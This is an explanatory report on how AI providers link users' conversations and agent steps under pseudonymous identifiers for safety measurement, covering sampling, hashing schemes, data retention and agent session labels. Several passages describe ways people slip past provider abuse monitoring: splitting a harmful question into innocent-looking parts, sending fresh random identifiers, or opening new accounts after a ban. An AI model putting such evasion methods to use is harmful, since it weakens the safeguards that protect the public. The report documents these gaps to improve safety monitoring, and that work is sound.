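# Privacy-preserving user identifiers and session linking for AI safety measurement

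## Why safety researchers link conversations, and what linking involves

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep records of every message, every conversation (one thread of messages between a user and the system) and every step an AI agent takes when it works through a task with software tools. Session linking means joining the records that come from the same user or the same task. The company does this by attaching a user identifier to each record, a string that stays the same for each user. The identifier may reveal who the person is, as an email address usually does, or it may be a pseudonym, which stays the same across records without naming the person. Safety researchers want to link records because some harms take weeks to develop and leave little trace in any single conversation. Linking also reduces privacy, because the more of someone's conversations are stored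 under one pseudonym, the easier it is to work out who that person is.

Suppose 100 users have 10 conversations each, and an automated classifier flags 20 of the 1,000 conversations (2%) for signs of emotional dependence on the chatbot. Those 20 could come from two users who were flagged in all ten of their conversations, in which case 2% of users seem to have a lasting problem. They could also come from twenty users, a fifth of the total, who were flagged once each. A company would want to respond quite differently to these two cases, but it can't tell them apart without identifiers showing which conversations belong to the same user.

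Counting users and counting messages can give very different results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. For suicide, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the definitions also differ. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Weekly per-user figures require linking each user's conversations within that week. But as in the 100-user puzzle, if 0.15% of users show heightened attachment every week, they could be the same people all year or new people each week.

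Growing dependence is the clearest example of a question that requires linking a user's conversations over a longer period. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) linked conversations using OpenAI's internal user identifiers and fitted a trend line to emotional cues across each heavy user's days of use. The cues held steady or declined for most of these users but rose for a small number, an increase that an average over everyone would have hidden.

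Escalation is similar. Some participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots, in hundreds of conversations, within months. Reading one of those conversations shows well under a hundredth of a participant's exchanges.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It assessed each conversation in isolation, and notes that some inferences, such as whether a user acted on the advice, need context from other conversations. If someone sends a message that Claude drafted, regrets it, and never returns to that thread to say so, the regret is not counted. This is one reason the paper treats its rates of actual harm as a likely lower bound. Grading is also difficult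 without links, because a conversation counts as "moderate" on one scale if the user "regularly" relies on the AI for value judgments, which is hard to judge from a single transcript.

Signs of harmful intent can also be spread across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who give a subtle sign of harmful intent in one conversation and make a related request in another that looks harmless by itself. After OpenAI gave the model notes on earlier conversations and trained it to use them, safe responses in multi-conversation tests improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI designed those tests to be hard, so the gains are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but they suggest that the missing context mattered.

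The last question concerns people who supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share is above 40% among users with 750 sessions. To compare users by experience in this way, researchers have to count each account's sessions.

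### How much to join

Some of these questions need more linking than others. Linkage granularity is how much an analyst joins under one identifier, from a single request to all of one person's requests.

| Joined under one identifier | What an analyst can see | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| A single request | What one call asked for and got | Whether it belongs to a longer task |
| A session | The steps of one task or one sitting | Whether the user ever comes back |
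| A month of use | How many distinct users a problem affects, and how often it recurs for each | Slow change, and return after a long break |
| An account's whole history | Change from first use to latest use | The same person's other accounts |
| One person's several accounts | Return under a new account, for instance after a ban | Use of other companies' systems |

A session is a run of activity that the analyst treats as one unit, so the analyst has to decide where it ends. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a warm persona with a neutral one on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chatbot platform. Each user there had a single permanent thread, so a "conversation" was the user's entire history. To get a smaller unit, the researchers started a new session whenever at least 30 minutes separated two consecutive rounds. A round was one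 user message plus everything the chatbot returned before the next one. Over the 18-day experiment, this rule divided the threads of 9,586 users into 16,511 sessions, about 1.7 per user, averaging just under seven minutes each.

The 30-minute cut-off is a convention, and changing it can change the session count. In the paper's example, a user asks for a product image, returns after 40 minutes with a personal problem, and asks a factual question after another 47 minutes. A 30-minute cut-off gives three sessions, while a 60-minute cut-off gives one. Li and colleagues repeated their analysis with cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes, and the main results held. This supports their comparison between two groups whose threads they divided in the same way, which found that the warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1%. It gives less support to any figure for sessions per user on the platform,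 because that figure depends on the cut-off.

Using gaps in time to divide activity into sessions works better for chat than for agents, which may work for an hour without a message from the user or sit idle until someone approves the next step. For an agent, the natural session is all the steps of one task. Anthropic could reconstruct these sessions for Claude Code, its own product, but had no reliable way to do so for requests that other companies' software sends to its models.

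### Sampling conversations or sampling accounts

Identifiers are of little use if the sample contains only fragments of users' histories. Researchers rarely analyse every conversation, and the simplest alternative is to sample conversations at random. In a 1% sample, the chance of missing a user with 20 conversations altogether is 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8%. The chance of including exactly one of their conversations is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 16.5%. The chance of including two or more is only about 1.7%, and even two conversations show little about how a user's behaviour changes over time. For a user with 200 conversations, the chance of including two or more is about 60%, so the users who appear more than once are disproportionately the heaviest users.

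The remedy is to draw 1% of accounts and keep every conversation each of them had. The volume of text is about the same, and now every user in the sample comes with a full sequence. (So does the privacy problem, since the researcher holds complete histories instead of scattered fragments.)

Large usage studies sample users' activity in different ways. Anthropic based a report on agentic coding on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people over roughly half a year. That is an average of 1.7 sessions per person, for a tool whose users spend an average of 20 hours a week in it, so the sample has plenty of data for describing sessions but very little for following individual users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. One was drawn by conversation, so heavy users counted in proportion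 to their messages. The other included up to six messages from each user. The first suits questions about what ChatGPT is used for overall, and the second suits questions about what a typical user does with it. Neither contains users' whole histories.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 both across the population and by individual users. For the population, they sampled about 1,000 conversations a day for six months. For individuals, they sampled 11,905 users and kept all 812,650 of their conversations. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a simple random sample of accounts would have included few heavy users. They instead sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more.

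### What can go wrong when researchers follow accounts

Longitudinal research follows the same people or accounts over time, and a long-standing problem is that some of them leave. For example, half of all new users of a coding agent might let it run unsupervised in 10% of their sessions and the other half in 40%, for an average of 25%. If the cautious half quits within a few months and the remaining users don't change their behavior, the average still rises to 40%, which looks like growing trust.

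Anthropic's curve for Claude Code compares accounts at different levels of experience, so some of its rise could come about in this way. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that more experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and succeed more often. The report treats this as evidence of learning, but some of the difference could arise in the same way. Hicke and Tomlinson found that their heaviest Copilot users wrote more complex messages and completed more tasks than light users, but these differences were already present early on. A user's own messages became only 6–10% more complex over time.

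New users can cause the opposite problem, making a population appear to change more than its individual members do. Copilot's user population changed about three times as much as individual users did over the same months, and Hicke and Tomlinson traced most of the difference to later arrivals with different habits. An analyst with unlinked conversations would have seen only the overall change and might well have concluded that people were learning. By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found that the fall in the work-related share of ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025 came mainly from changing use within existing groups of users who had signed up at the same time, and less from the mix of new users. The overall trend alone could not have shown which explanation applied to either product. *Who's in Charge?* had this problem with 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Signs of potential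 harm rose during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether users had become more willing to disclose their troubles or more vulnerable users had started to leave ratings.

Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people. Logged-in ChatGPT users are counted by email address, and Chatterji and colleagues note that one person may have several. Users who are not logged in are counted by browser cookie, so anyone who clears their cookies or uses a second device is counted as a new user. Sharing causes the opposite error, since a family on one account looks like a single person behaving erratically. Both errors get worse when researchers have only network addresses. For WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each hashed IP address (a code computed from the address) as a user. They discarded the busiest addresses and those that appeared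 in more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 677,000 conversations, and they still advise caution about every user-level result from that dataset.

Splitting matters for safety because it can make a persistent case look like a passing one, which is the confusion linking is meant to prevent. For example, if a user clears cookies after each of ten conversations and the classifier flags all ten, that person appears in the data as ten users with one flag each.

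### Pseudonyms, and what the link is for

Pseudonymisation means processing data so that nobody can tie it to a person without additional information, which is kept separately. For example, a company might replace each email address with a random code and lock away the list that matches codes to addresses. Anonymisation goes further, so that nobody in the data can be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. European law has its own tests for whether data meets this standard. Re-identification is working out who a record without a name belongs to. Someone could do this with the list of codes, or from the text itself if linking puts a town from one conversation, an employer from a second and an illness from a third under the same code.

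Writers on AI use often use these terms loosely. Hicke and Tomlinson call the Copilot identifiers "anonymized ids", but an identifier that joins someone's chats across fifty days is a pseudonym. They protected users more by having software remove details such as email addresses before the analysis and by publishing only figures that covered more than 200 users. Such rules, like the formal limits of differential privacy, protect the information that is released but leave the stored histories linked.

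How much linking a provider can justify depends on how it will use the results. A researcher measuring a population needs to know whether two records come from the same user, but not who that user is. The researcher can also tolerate some errors in the links and can delete the pseudonyms when the study ends.

Unlike measurement, acting against an individual requires a link that leads back to a real account, and an error in linking could result in action against the wrong person. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company handles users who appear to be planning to harm others. A small team reads their conversations, may ban the account, and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

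Linking may also have to connect different accounts used by the same person. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described such a case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI after the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered their second account only after the perpetrator's name became public.

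OpenAI's safety summaries, which are notes on a user's earlier conversations, fall somewhere between these uses. OpenAI restricts them to serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited time. They link one user's conversations so that ChatGPT can answer that user more carefully. This requires matching conversations to the right account, but not knowing the user's name.

A pseudonym that changes on the first of every month would let a researcher count how many users the classifier flagged in March and how often it flagged each one. But it would not help the company recognise someone it banned in February.

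## Identifiers that developers send with API requests

OpenAI can tell which ChatGPT conversations come from the same account because it runs the accounts, but it can't do this for people who use its models through another company's product. That company, the developer, sends requests to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software communicate with another's. Each request includes a password-like code that identifies the developer for billing, but nothing that distinguishes one of the developer's users from another.

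Suppose a homework app has 50,000 students, and the model provider receives all their questions under the app's single API key. If a classifier flags 30 questions about making toxins in a week, the provider can't tell whether one student asked all 30 or 30 students asked one each, and it can only suspend the whole app. The developer knows its users, so the usual remedy is for it to attach a user identifier to each request.

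### OpenAI's safety identifier

OpenAI's field for this string is called `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to hash each user's username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't receive identifying information. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length code. It always gives the same code for the same text, and nobody can run it backwards. SHA-256, a common one, turns every email address into a string of 64 letters and digits. For people who try a product without logging in, the developer can send a session ID instead.

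The new field replaced an older one called `user`, which also helped OpenAI reuse stored work when requests were similar. OpenAI has moved that function to a separate field, `prompt_cache_key`, so a developer can now group requests for speed without changing the string that identifies the user.

With GPT-5, OpenAI began to sort requests by risk. If one organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue, usually for seven days, it cuts the organisation off from the model. When the developer sends identifiers, OpenAI can act against a single user instead. It may hold back the start of an answer while it runs more checks. If it detects a violation with high confidence, it blocks the identifier, and every later GPT-5 request with that identifier returns an error. These measures currently apply to suspicious activity in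 biology and chemistry, and OpenAI cannot unblock an individual identifier.

The rules for cybersecurity are milder. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a user may lose access temporarily, after human review and warnings, and the developer can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends. So a student whom OpenAI wrongly blocks over a hacking question may regain access under the same identifier, unlike one whom it wrongly blocks over a chemistry question. If the developer sends no identifiers, the entire organisation may lose access. That threat is probably the main reason for developers to send identifiers, since OpenAI recommends them but doesn't require them.

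A stable identifier also lets developers trace a warning back to one of their own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, identifiers don't carry over between APIs or sessions, so the developer has to send the same value again with each image request and each new voice connection. If the homework app sends it with text requests but not with voice connections, the identifier covers only part of each student's activity. The identifier also marks only the user, so it doesn't show which of a user's requests belong to the same job by an AI agent.

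### Anthropic's field and the gateways

Anthropic has an equivalent field, `user_id`, in the metadata of each request. It tells developers to use a random ID, a hash or another opaque string, and to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. Anthropic may use the field to help detect abuse, but its description of the field contains no blocking rules like OpenAI's. *Reference Endpoints* also lists an optional `safety_identifier` for Open Responses, a request format that models from different companies can share.

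Some developers send their requests through a gateway, a service that connects one piece of software to many model providers. The gateway described in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* passes the developer's user identifier on unchanged, as `safety_identifier` to OpenAI and Meta and as `user_id` to Anthropic. If one provider fails and the gateway switches to another, it sends the same identifier with the request. Several providers may then hold the same pseudonym for the same person, and anyone who obtained two providers' logs could use it to link that person's records. A developer can avoid this by setting separate values for OpenAI and Anthropic, which override the shared one.

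Vercel limits the string to 64 characters, and in one request format it cuts off any characters past that. A SHA-256 code fits exactly. But if a developer's identifiers are a long fixed prefix followed by a user number, the cut could remove the number and leave all of its users with the same identifier.

OpenRouter, another gateway, uses the developer's string to compute a hashed identity and sends only that to the model provider. If a developer uses plain email addresses, OpenRouter sees them but the provider doesn't. This prevents two providers from matching their records only if OpenRouter computes a different identity for each, which its documentation doesn't specify. Requests without an identifier share one identity for the developer's whole account, so one user's violation can lead a provider to block everyone. OpenRouter also lets developers register users and later deactivate them,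 but deactivation doesn't stop a user's requests, so developers have to block users in their own software.

### From a plain hash to a rotating key

OpenAI advises developers to hash email addresses but doesn't say which hash function to use or whether to use a secret key. The simplest version, a hash without a key, barely hides the address.

**Plain hash.** An attacker who has the identifiers can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for matches, even though nobody can reverse SHA-256 itself. Hardware that computes 10 billion hashes a second could test 10 billion addresses, more than one for every person alive, in one second. That speed is an assumption, but at a thousandth of it the search would still take only about 17 minutes. Phone numbers are even easier to guess, because the attacker can try all 10 billion ten-digit strings without needing a list.

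A deliberately slow hash function helps only a little. At 10,000 hashes a second, hashing the list of addresses takes about 12 days, and checking whether one particular person uses the app takes only one hash.

The attacker could also be the provider. A company with its own chatbot already holds its users' email addresses. If it hashed 500 million of them, which would take a twentieth of a second at the faster speed, it could match people in a developer's app to their chatbot accounts. OpenAI's documentation doesn't suggest that it does this, but a plain hash wouldn't prevent it. The provider could also follow someone between apps without knowing their address, because a homework app and a therapy app that both send the SHA-256 hash of the same address would be sending the same identifier.

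**Salted hash.** The developer adds a random string, called a salt, to the address before hashing it, so the identifier is H(salt + address) instead of H(address). Companies that store passwords typically give each user a different salt and store it next to the hash. An attacker who steals both has to repeat the one-second search for each user, which takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for 100,000 users. Finding any single user still takes only one second. To protect individuals, the developer has to keep the salt secret from the attacker, which makes it a key.

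A **keyed hash** is a code computed from an input and a secret key. The standard construction is HMAC, which makes the identifier HMAC(key, email address). Without the key, an attacker can't work out which code an email address produces, even with a complete list of addresses.

An attacker can't feasibly guess the key if it is long and random. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. An attacker who has an account on the app and somehow learns its identifier could test keys against that pair. At 10 billion keys a second, trying them all would take around 10⁶⁷ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

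If the key leaks, anyone who also has the identifiers can again use the one-second search on every identifier that the developer computed with that key. Changing the key afterwards protects only new requests, and the old identifiers remain exposed for as long as the provider keeps them. The attacker still needs material from two companies, since the developer holds the key and the provider holds the logs of what people asked.

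The developer itself can always work out who is behind an identifier. It has to, if it is to act on a warning from the provider. A keyed hash is therefore a pseudonym and doesn't make anyone anonymous. (Whether a hashed email address counts as personal data in the provider's hands is a question for European data-protection law.)

**Random ID in a table.** The developer can also generate a long random number when someone opens an account and store it in a table next to the account. The number doesn't depend on the user's email address, so an attacker can't match it to a person by guessing addresses and would have to steal the table. Unlike a hash of the address, the number also stays the same when the user changes their email address.

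A table lets the developer cut the link for one student by deleting that student's row and any copies of it. The string in the provider's logs then no longer leads back to the student's account. With a keyed hash, anyone who has the key and the student's address can compute the string again. The drawback of a table is that the developer has to look up the string in it for each request and mustn't lose it.

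An ordinary account number can serve the same purpose if outsiders can't look up whose it is. OpenAI's code examples use `user_123456`, which looks more like an account number than a hash. OpenAI also advises developers to hash such internal numbers, but hashing without a key adds very little protection, because an attacker could hash a million account numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second to find a match.

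**A different key for each recipient.** A developer that uses two model providers can keep one key for OpenAI and another for Anthropic. The two companies then receive different strings for the same student and can't match their records by identifier. They could still match them by content, for instance if the student pasted the same essay into both. The drawback for safety is that a person blocked by one provider can carry on with the other, and neither provider can connect that person's activity across the two.

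**Key rotation** means replacing the key on a schedule, such as monthly. Every user gets a new identifier each time, so less history is linked to each one. With monthly rotation, a leaked key exposes only one month's identifiers if the developer has destroyed the old keys.

Rotation also breaks user counts and blocks that need to last longer than a month. An app with the same 1,000 users in March and April would send 2,000 identifiers over the two months, so a provider counting identifiers would count each user twice. Blocks also lapse whenever the key changes, so the developer has to keep its own list of blocked accounts and reject their requests before they reach the provider. Monthly rotation goes against OpenAI's instructions, which ask for a stable identifier. A developer that wants both privacy and lasting blocks would do better with a random ID or a separate long-lived key for each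 provider.

### What the identifiers miss

If a developer sends a stable identifier for each user, the provider can count how many of those users its classifiers flag and see whether the same users return. If the provider keeps the text of requests, it can also read a user's requests together, including ones that look harmless on their own.

The identifier field is optional, and some developers leave it empty, so the provider can link their requests only to the organisation. Any estimate of the share of API users with a particular problem leaves out these developers' users. Developers who send identifiers probably also police their users more carefully. If so, the estimate would be too low for the API overall. A developer that wanted to hide misuse could send a new random string with every request. A thousand flagged requests would then look like a thousand users with one flag each, and only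 organisation-wide limits would catch them.

Identifiers can also change by accident. OpenRouter advises developers against using random strings that differ between requests, but other causes are less obvious. Anna@example.com and anna@example.com normally reach the same inbox but have different hashes, so an app that hashes addresses without first converting them to lower case may give one person two identifiers. Someone who doesn't log in may also get a new session ID at each visit, as can happen with browser cookies.

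Shared logins make blocking less precise. If a class of 30 uses one login for the homework app, a single student's questions about toxins could get the whole class blocked.

The most serious gap is that blocked people can open new accounts. OpenAI warns that its blocks work only if developers prevent this. If the identifier is a hash of an email address, a person can get a new one by setting up another free mailbox. OpenAI's general safety advice is to require users to log in, and it says that linking the login to an existing Gmail, LinkedIn or Facebook account may help. It adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. These measures make evasion harder, but they also give the developer much more information about all its users, most of whom will never do anything wrong. Some cryptographic pseudonyms aim to avoid this by limiting each person to one identity without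 revealing who they are.

The Tumbler Ridge case suggests that evasion is a problem even for a company that controls its own sign-up page. *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on O'Leary's letter, but its headline goes slightly further than the letter. O'Leary wrote that the perpetrator "had used a second ChatGPT account" but did not say when it was opened. She mentioned it in a passage about banned users who try to create new accounts, which suggests that it was opened after the ban. If it already existed in June 2025, OpenAI had failed to connect two existing accounts, which is a somewhat different problem from detecting a banned user who returns.

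It's also unclear whether a better link would have prevented the attack. When OpenAI banned the first account, human reviewers had looked at it and decided that it didn't meet the company's threshold for contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that under the newer criteria OpenAI would refer that account. So OpenAI had an earlier chance to alert the police that didn't depend on linking accounts.

### When the provider doesn't keep the requests

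A provider can use an identifier to link only the records it still has. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which excludes prompts and responses from these logs, but OpenAI still retains images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

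OpenAI can still act against individual identifiers under Zero Data Retention. Its cybersecurity rules include checks on each request, which may interrupt an answer partway through. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may restrict the identifier or the whole organisation. It presumably has to keep some kind of tally to know when a threshold has been passed, even though it doesn't keep the text.

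A tally helps only when individual requests look suspicious. If someone splits a dangerous question into ten innocent-looking ones, the classifier flags none of them and the tally stays at zero. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI described this weakness in its existing checks for zero-data-retention customers, which judge each interaction separately. The same announcement introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and OpenAI's staff can't read the content.

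Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, which is normally OpenAI's maximum, when customers use its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It does this because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Eligible customers can use these models without retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's replacement system is ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that system, which will let customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts.

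| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are kept | Review by the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Zero Data Retention | Not in the abuse-monitoring logs | None, apart from the exception for images |
| OpenAI: Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | On infrastructure the customer controls | None; staff see the type and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI: Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | On OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | None unless the law requires it |
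| OpenAI: Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Possible for flagged content |
| Anthropic: default for Covered Models | With Anthropic, for at least 30 days | Automated review by default |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | Not required; alerts go to the customer |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw Zero Data Retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, and to apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead. It uses Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

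Anthropic argues for keeping a history partly because logins can be stolen. A thief who uses an employee's credentials sends requests under the employee's identity, and each request may look normal. A system can detect the thief by a change from the employee's usual behavior, but only if it has a record of that behavior. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore analyzes a rolling window of traffic across sessions and accounts, and sends any alerts to the customer's own staff.

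OpenAI was still testing Private Safety Processing with its first customers in August 2026, and Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from that autumn. Neither announcement includes a detection rate, so it's hard to judge how much misuse the systems catch compared with ordinary logs. Leaving the investigation to the customer should work well when a thief or rogue employee misuses the model, but much less well when the customer does. Separate storage could also make it harder to follow one person across companies. Someone who splits a harmful project between two companies' apps would leave part of the evidence in each company's cloud account, probably under different identifiers.

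## Linking the steps of an AI agent: Anthropic's study of autonomy

When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may send the model dozens of requests, one after each file it reads or test it runs. Anthropic couldn't reliably link such requests when they came through its public API, so for its February 2026 study of agent autonomy it individually analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an agent, such as running a command or sending an email. For Claude Code, Anthropic had complete sessions and could follow an account from one session to the next.

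This makes the study a natural comparison of linked and unlinked data from one company. The comparison is imperfect because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering, while the API serves thousands of customers with many kinds of products.

### What single tool calls could show

Claude scored each sampled call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. It could see only the instructions and the conversation up to that point. By its estimates, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Most of the activity was low-risk, but one group of calls, which hid code for stealing API keys inside what looked like ordinary development work, averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were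 security tests, but it couldn't confirm this. Claude also sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement, so the true figures for oversight are probably lower.

A share of calls is also hard to turn into a share of tasks. Suppose every task takes 100 calls. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible actions, there are 0.8 of them per task on average. If no task includes more than one, 80% of tasks include an irreversible action. If they are all in tasks that consist of nothing else, the share could be as low as 0.8%. Those are very different levels of risk, and unlinked data can't show which is closer to the truth.

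Sampling by call also over-counts agents that make many calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sampled calls. If a coding task took 50 calls and every other task took five, coding would account for only about 9% of tasks. Anthropic (2026) describes a related distortion in its March Economic Index report. Claude Code splits its work into small API calls, and the analysis labelled these as distinct tasks.

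### What the linked sessions added

| Finding from Claude Code | What Anthropic had to join |
|---|---|
| The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 | The requests within one turn |
| Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December | All the turns in a session |
| Full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions | Each account's sessions, at least well enough to count them |
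| Interruptions rose from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users | The same |

A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. "Longest" means the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, while the longest turns grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition also played a part. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. A figure that depends on one turn in a thousand can easily shift when the mix of users changes.

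Experienced users use auto-approval more but also interrupt Claude more often. Anthropic suggests that they haven't given up oversight and have mostly moved from approving actions to monitoring them. Users who approve every action can stop Claude at each step, so they rarely need to interrupt it, while users who let it run have to step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of monitoring. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

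The API data showed a similar pattern that was harder to interpret. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People may supervise less when the work is hardest, or complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users who supervise in a different way, as in Claude Code. Anthropic couldn't tell which because it couldn't measure API users' experience.

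### Did people change, or did different people stay?

The auto-approval curve covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the study came out five months later, a user had to average nearly five sessions a day. The far end of the curve therefore describes extremely heavy users, who may have been more willing than most to auto-approve Claude's actions from the start. The models and the product also improved between these users' tenth and 750th sessions.

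One check would be to look at the first 50 sessions of only the accounts that reached 750. If those users already auto-approved 40% of the time, their rate did not rise with experience. Individual histories would also show whether trust builds up slowly. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and a user can change that setting in a moment, so the average would rise smoothly even if many users each switched once, at different times.

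Statistical controls only partly solve this problem. In the Economic Index data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had success rates about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow tasks, and about 4 with further controls for factors such as model and country. This makes it less likely that experienced users succeeded more only because they chose easier tasks, but no control can account for people who gave up on Claude before the sample began.

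Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead measured users' expertise, with Claude rating how expert the user seemed at the task in each of roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude based its ratings on how precise the user's directions were, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

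Each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and twelve in expert ones. Novice sessions reached "verified success", which required hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Judging success requires the whole session, since the evidence often comes at the end. The expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, so a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

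These results compare sessions and don't track anyone's progress. The study linked each person's sessions mainly to avoid treating them as independent evidence, which a temporary pseudonym would also allow. Still, Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from file names, documents and vocabulary. The study left out non-interactive use, which makes up a substantial share of activity and probably has the least human supervision.

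### Labels that the agent sends

Anthropic's autonomy study calls for companies to work together on privacy-preserving ways to join API requests into sessions. The most direct way is for the agent's software to label its own requests. Anthropic's *LLM gateway configuration* describes three labels that Claude Code sends. The first identifies the session, the second identifies the subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job), and the third identifies the agent that started the subagent, if that agent was itself a subagent. An analyst can use these labels to reconstruct how an agent divided up its work. Subagents get a new ID each time they start, so the ID can't be used to track a person.

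NVIDIA's *Session IDs* describes a similar scheme in Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models. Dynamo recognises Claude Code's labels and accepts its own equivalent labels from other agents.

Labels cause errors when systems use them differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, also includes an agent ID. This ID identifies an agent, such as a "Math Tutor", so thousands of students could share one. An analyst who mistook it for a session ID would merge all their work into a single task. OpenTelemetry has a separate conversation ID, which software should fill in when it has one readily available, according to *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*.

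According to LLM Gateway, a service like OpenRouter, Claude Code puts a session ID inside the `user_id` field of its requests. Anyone who counted each distinct value as a user would make the opposite error and count one person's ten sessions as ten people.

A random label that expires with the task reveals little by itself, but the risk grows when services pass it to one another. W3C's *Trace Context*, a web standard, defines a random trace ID that services pass along so that engineers can see which requests came from the same action. It forbids putting personal information in the ID, but acknowledges that a service could use the ID to connect two requests, then use information in one to guess who made the other. For example, an agent might book a flight and look up a clinic under the same trace ID. A company that handled both requests could connect the name on the booking to the clinic search.

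W3C calls these concerns "theoretical rather than practical" and allows services to start a new trace ID, though it prefers that they do so rarely. Nick Doty, who reviewed the standard for W3C's privacy group in 2020, objected that it understated some risks and left some protections unspecified or even discouraged them. His objection seems stronger now because an agent may contact many services for one person within minutes.

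### Matching repeated text

A provider can sometimes link requests that carry no label. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation with each request, adding the newest material at the end. If the first request contains messages A and B, the second contains A, B, C and D. The provider can store a hash of each request and look for later requests that begin with the same text.

Linking an agent's steps doesn't require readable text. The Mooncake trace, a published set of records from the service behind the Kimi chatbot, contains hashes of blocks of text instead of the text, as *TraceLab* (2026) notes. *SMetric* (2026) analysed two hours of traffic from a commercial coding agent whose requests carried no session identifier. The researchers later reconstructed the sessions, worked out which request led to which, and kept the content only in hashed form.

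Matching requests from the first character fails when the beginning changes. Before version 2.1.181, Claude Code put a token that differed with every request near the start of its instructions, according to Anthropic's guide for gateway operators. A gateway that compared requests this way would have found no matches. Some agents also drop old messages. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) reports that Agno, a framework for building agents, sends only a limited window of past runs. If one request contains messages A to E and the next contains C to G, they share three messages but begin differently. The paper's test looks for a request's messages as an unbroken sequence anywhere in the history, and a provider could look for overlapping sequences in a similar way.

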